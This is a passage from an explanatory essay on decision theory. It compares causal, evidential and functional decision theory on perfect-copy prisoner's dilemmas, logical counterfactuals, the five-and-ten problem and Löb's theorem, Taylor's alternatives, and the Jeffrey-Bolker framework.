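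"Control" also usually runs one way, as when a driver controls her car. Carlsmith accepts that control between copies runs both ways, so he needs a broader notion on which you control whatever reliably goes along with your choice. The dispute is then about whether control in this broad sense matters to a decision.

### The causalist's reply

A causal decision theorist can agree that the whiteboards will match but deny that this gives you a reason to cooperate. On Lewis's rule for counterfactuals, if you are going to defect, the closest world where you cooperate has a small fault in your computer but none in the copy's. In that world, you send away a million dollars and get nothing. If you are going to cooperate, the copy will too, and you would get $1,001,000 if you defected. In either case, cooperating leaves you $1,000 worse off than defecting would.

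Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends this reply with a case in which Twinky and her clone get five years each in prison if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Schwarz thinks Twinky should confess, and that this is one of several situations in which people would be better off if they were irrational. If we want agents who do well in such situations, he would rather change what they care about than how they choose. Suppose Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if Twinky does too and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve ten years in total whatever Twinky does. Silence is then never worse for her than confessing and is sometimes better, so CDT permits it and usually requires it.

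Carlsmith thinks calling cooperation irrational here is less plausible than calling one-boxing irrational. No powerful predictor is rewarding people for irrational choices. His argument is that you have a direct reason to press the button now, rather than that you should have turned yourself into a cooperator before Monday. He also objects that CDT uses the wrong figures. If your credence that the copy will cooperate is 1%, CDT values cooperating at $10,000. But you know that you will get a million dollars if you cooperate, so you should not expect $10,000.

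Soares and Levinstein use Ahmed's variant of the case of Death's appointment book to make a similar complaint. You are already in Damascus, Death's prediction is perfect, your life is worth $1,000 to you, and travel to Aleppo is free. For $1, you can buy a truly random coin and let it pick the city, which gives you a 50% chance of escaping. Without the coin, you will certainly die. But if q is your credence that Death is going to Damascus, then under CDT the value of staying is 1,000(1 − q) and the value of going to Aleppo is 1,000q. One of these is always at least 500, and the coin is worth only 500 − 1 = 499, so under CDT you should not buy it.

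This is a serious objection to the usual versions of CDT, though Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version might recommend the coin. Under both FDT and EDT, staying and leaving each have a value of 0, and the coin has a value of 499.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people who follow FDT generally do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success, and he gives an example in which they do worse. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children in order to secure his own existence, even though he certainly exists already. People in his position who follow FDT have much worse lives than those who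 follow CDT.

Schwarz says that in a related case about blackmail, neither side can prove its judgment right from neutral premises, and that seems true here as well. But perfect copies are a harder case for a causalist than Newcomb's problem, because two of the four cells in the table describe things that cannot happen if both computers work properly. You don't influence whether the computers run the same program without faults, so under Kment's rule you hold this fixed if you are certain of it. Each option then has only one possible outcome, and you should cooperate. You should also cooperate under selective CDT if you are certain that a mismatch would violate the laws of nature. A causalist who ignores impossible outcomes in Ahmed's bets has the same reason to ignore them here.

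### Supposing what a program cannot do

FDT has a difficulty that CDT and EDT avoid. Suppose your program returns "defect" for the input you have received. This is a mathematical truth, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. Under FDT, you assess cooperating by supposing that the same program returns "cooperate" for the same input, which is true in no possible world. A statement about what would follow from such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual.

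The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on FDT, contrasts the counterfactuals FDT needs with ordinary ones. In an ordinary counterfactual, we imagine a consistent world with different physical facts but the same laws of logic. FDT would require us to imagine worlds with different logical truths, and it isn't clear how to make this kind of reasoning precise.

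In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose your program returns "cooperate". Then either your program returns "cooperate" or the copy sends you five million dollars. But you can prove that your program does not return "cooperate", so the copy sends you five million dollars. You could derive in the same way that the copy sends you nothing, so the supposition gives no guidance.

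Schwarz points out that mathematicians reason in this way when they assume there is a largest prime number and derive a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. He adds that an agent's credences under such a supposition would violate the laws of probability. She would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the program returns "defect", while also being certain that it returns "cooperate".

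Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. Mathematicians can reason about both possibilities as they would about tomorrow's weather because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. The comparison therefore helps only while a program hasn't yet worked out what it will do. Once the program has a proof of its own output, it can no longer treat the other output as something that might be true.

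Yudkowsky and Soares reject one way of avoiding impossible suppositions, which is to ask what would happen if you ran a different program. If you imagine running a different program while the copy still runs your actual one, nothing makes the two choices match. To keep them matched, you have to imagine the copy behaving as if your actual program had returned a different output, which is the supposition you were trying to avoid. Schwarz suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" instead, which is possible, since some agents do choose A. But FDT would still need a reason to suppose that the copy is that kind of agent too.

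FDT's formula needs a diagram showing which events depend on the output of which function, and for now FDT assumes that someone can supply it. The diagram is easy to draw for perfect copies, where one function determines both actions. It is harder to draw when a predictor uses a rough model of you, because FDT then needs a measure of how similar two programs are. Soares and Levinstein admit that there is no full theory of such similarity or of logical counterfactuals. Williamson and Sandgren's impossible worlds would not provide that theory, because their rule was designed for bets on the laws of nature and does not specify which logical truths should change together.

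### The five-and-ten problem

A program that tries to do without logical counterfactuals by proving what each of its actions leads to can go wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives an example. A program must take either $5 or $10, and it is designed to get as much money as possible. It has its own source code and a complete description of its surroundings, which give it whichever amount it takes. It searches for a proof that taking $5 leads to more money than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes $5, and otherwise it takes $10.

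We would expect the search to fail, since taking $10 obviously leads to more money. Consider, however, this proposition:

P: If the program takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0.

The program can prove P with the help of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about itself. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, if the system PA, a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", then PA already proves φ. If the program uses PA and searches for long enough, the argument goes as follows:

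1. Suppose that P is provable. The program will then find a proof of it.
2. According to P, taking $5 leads to $5 and taking $10 leads to nothing, so the program takes $5.
3. Since the program takes $5, it gets $5, and the first half of P is true.
4. Since it does not take $10, the second half of P is also true. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, because it knows its own code, so it can prove this conditional.
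6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The program finds the proof and takes $5.

The proof is correct. The program takes $5, so "if it takes $10, it gets nothing" is true as a material conditional, simply because the "if" part is false. The mistake is to use this kind of conditional to compare actions. The comparison should use the counterfactual that if the program had taken $10, it would have got $10. *Embedded Agency* calls misleading conditionals of this kind spurious counterfactuals.

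Experience may not correct the error, because a program that always takes $5 never observes what happens when it takes $10. Uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either, since a program that assigns only 95% probability to facing this choice can still make the same argument conditional on facing it. Spurious proofs can also be short, so a harder environment doesn't necessarily prevent the program from finding them.

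A common remedy is to have the program "play chicken", which means that if it ever proves it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. As long as its axioms prove only truths, it will never find such a proof, because finding one would make the conclusion false. The program therefore can't prove that it won't take $10 and then derive any claim at all about what happens if it does. The rule blocks this kind of proof, but it doesn't specify what would have happened if the program had taken the other action.

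Löb's theorem can also lead programs to a good result. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma is a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. If there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they cooperate. *Math for AI safety* also describes a simpler program, CliqueBot, which cooperates if and only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own.

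These examples support Carlsmith less than they might seem to, because FairBot and CliqueBot read their opponent's code before they choose, while Carlsmith's copies never look at each other. If you were deciding which program to enter in a game where programs read each other's code, your decision would causally affect what the opponent did, so CDT could recommend entering FairBot or CliqueBot.

### Taylor's two alternatives

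In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor argues that we should not need logical counterfactuals. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A. It takes action X, although it believes it could have taken Y. Later it runs A on the same observations, and A returns X. To maintain that it could have taken Y, the robot seems to need a world where A returns Y, but such a world is incoherent.

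Her first alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. There is only the sequence of actions it takes and observations it makes. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what follows from each action according to its beliefs. The possibilities exist only from its point of view. Once it knows that it took X, every conditional about taking Y becomes trivially true and therefore useless.

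This view makes it hard to say whether someone else chose well. An onlooker who has already run the robot's code knows that it will take X, so she has nothing to compare X with. In the dice and boxes example, someone who took the empty box Y objectively ought to have taken X, but it is unclear what could make that true if there are no facts about unchosen actions. The view also risks spurious counterfactuals, because the robot relies on the conditionals that caused trouble in the five-and-ten problem.

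Taylor's second alternative, which she came to prefer, is that if the robot had taken Y, its source code would have been different. A program's code determines its whole policy, which is what it would do after every possible series of observations. A robot that takes Y after seeing what this robot saw must therefore have different code, say B. A world where the robot runs B involves no contradiction, and the robot doesn't have to imagine A returning Y.

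The robot's programmers would then have written something else, so some earlier event would have been different too. The proposal is like Dorr's account of counterfactuals, which keeps the laws of nature and varies the past. In Carlsmith's case, the result depends on when the code changes. If the code had been different before the copying, both copies would run B, and the new choices would match. If someone had altered only your code afterwards, the copy would still run A, and CDT's reasoning would apply again. Taylor's proposal needs a rule for choosing between these changes, just as Lewis's rule has to specify when the small violation of law occurs.

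Critics have also asked which program B is, since many programs would have taken Y. Taylor accepts that the choice is not fully determined, though she thinks it often makes no difference. A more worrying objection concerns a program that has learned from long experience that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. Worlds where its code makes it go right may be very unlike the actual one, and in some of them going right might pay $100. If the program bases its choice on those worlds, it could go right for a reward that doesn't exist in the actual one. Taylor replies that it is even stranger to imagine a program designed to get the most money going right when left pays more. That is a fair point against logical counterfactuals, but it doesn't show that a world with different code is a good guide to the rewards in this one.

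### Following what a choice implies

Taylor had earlier developed the first alternative into a theory of choice, subjective implication decision theory. An agent works out what each action implies, given her beliefs, and chooses the one with the best implications. In Taylor's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent gets 10 if the other computer cooperates and a further 1 if her own defects. She believes that she runs on one computer, which therefore does whatever she does, and that the other has the same initial state, works in the same way and receives the same observations. Her beliefs imply that if she cooperates, both computers cooperate and she gets 10, whereas if she defects, both defect and she gets 1, so she cooperates.

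This reasoning never requires her to suppose that a mathematical truth is false. Taylor considers this an advantage over theories like FDT, because she doesn't think it is clear what intervening on a logical fact would mean. The theory also recommends one-boxing if the agent is sure of the prediction, since her beliefs then imply that she gets the million only by leaving the transparent box.

These are EDT's recommendations too. When a reader asked how the theories differ, Taylor agreed that hers was quite similar to EDT and accepted that an agent following it would pay in XOR Blackmail. This is a drawback for anyone who wanted FDT's results without its impossible suppositions. In the termite case, the agent believes that if she pays, her house is sound. This follows from what she knows about the letter as strictly as the other computer's action follows from hers. A theory based only on what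 her beliefs imply cannot distinguish the two cases. Taylor later noted that her theory has the problem of spurious counterfactuals unless the agent plays chicken.

Like Price's account of causation, the theory makes what depends on a choice relative to whoever is deliberating. Taylor compares this to motion, which two observers can describe differently without either being mistaken. One critic objected that determinism is a property of the whole universe, so if an outside observer knows that the robot's choice is determined, it is determined, whatever the robot thinks. The critic is right about determinism, but Taylor needs only the weaker claim that the robot doesn't know which option is determined. She can say that this ignorance leaves the robot with several options to consider, even though only one is compatible with its code.

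### What an agent has to be able to rank

In 2025, Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Benjamin Levinstein argued that part of the trouble comes from the mathematical framework decision theorists use. They defend a view they call subjective naturalism, which makes two demands on a model of an agent who is part of the physical world. The model should contain every proposition she can consider, including propositions about what she will do (richness), and leave out whatever she is certain cannot happen (austerity).

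The classic framework of the statistician Leonard Savage meets neither demand. Savage separates states, which are outside the agent's control, from consequences, and he defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The agent has credences in states but not in her own acts. To derive her credences and values from her preferences, Savage requires her to rank *every* such function. With two states and four consequences, there are 4² = 16 functions. In Carlsmith's case, one of the 16 assigns "we both cooperate" to the state where the copy defects. Even the ordinary act of defecting assigns to one state a consequence that you are certain will not happen, "I defect and the copy cooperates."

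Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein prefer a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It puts acts, states and consequences into a single collection of propositions, and it leaves out any proposition that the agent considers impossible. Every proposition A in the collection has a probability P(A) and a total v(A), which adds up the values of the worlds where A is true, each multiplied by its probability. The desirability of A is

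U(A) = v(A) / P(A)

Suppose you give a credence of 0.3 to both copies cooperating and 0.7 to both defecting. The total for "I cooperate" is 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000, so its desirability is 300,000 / 0.3 = 1,000,000. The total for "I defect" is 0.7 × 1,000 = 700, so its desirability is 700 / 0.7 = 1,000. The two outcomes in which the copies differ have a credence of 0, so they don't affect either desirability.

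EDT recommends the act with the highest desirability, which here is to cooperate. But Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein stress that they are choosing a way to represent an agent's beliefs and values, not a rule for making decisions. A causal decision theorist can also use Jeffrey and Bolker's framework by changing how the agent adjusts her credences when she supposes an act.

This neutrality has limits. Imaging, for example, assesses defecting by moving your 0.3 credence in mutual cooperation to a world where you defect and the copy still cooperates. If the framework leaves out that possibility, CDT has no suitable world to which it can assign the 0.3. A causalist must then either give up austerity or stop holding the copy's choice fixed. So although austerity doesn't entail EDT, someone who accepts it has already rejected the usual argument for defecting against a perfect copy.

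Austerity can also exclude too much. If you work through your own code before acting and become certain that you will defect, you think cooperating cannot happen, so it drops out of the collection and has no desirability. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about EDT, citing Spohn's observation that an agent who starts out certain of what she will do can be led to do anything. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein do not claim to have solved every such problem, and Herrmann thinks the framework needs additions before it can represent how an agent comes to see something as under her control.
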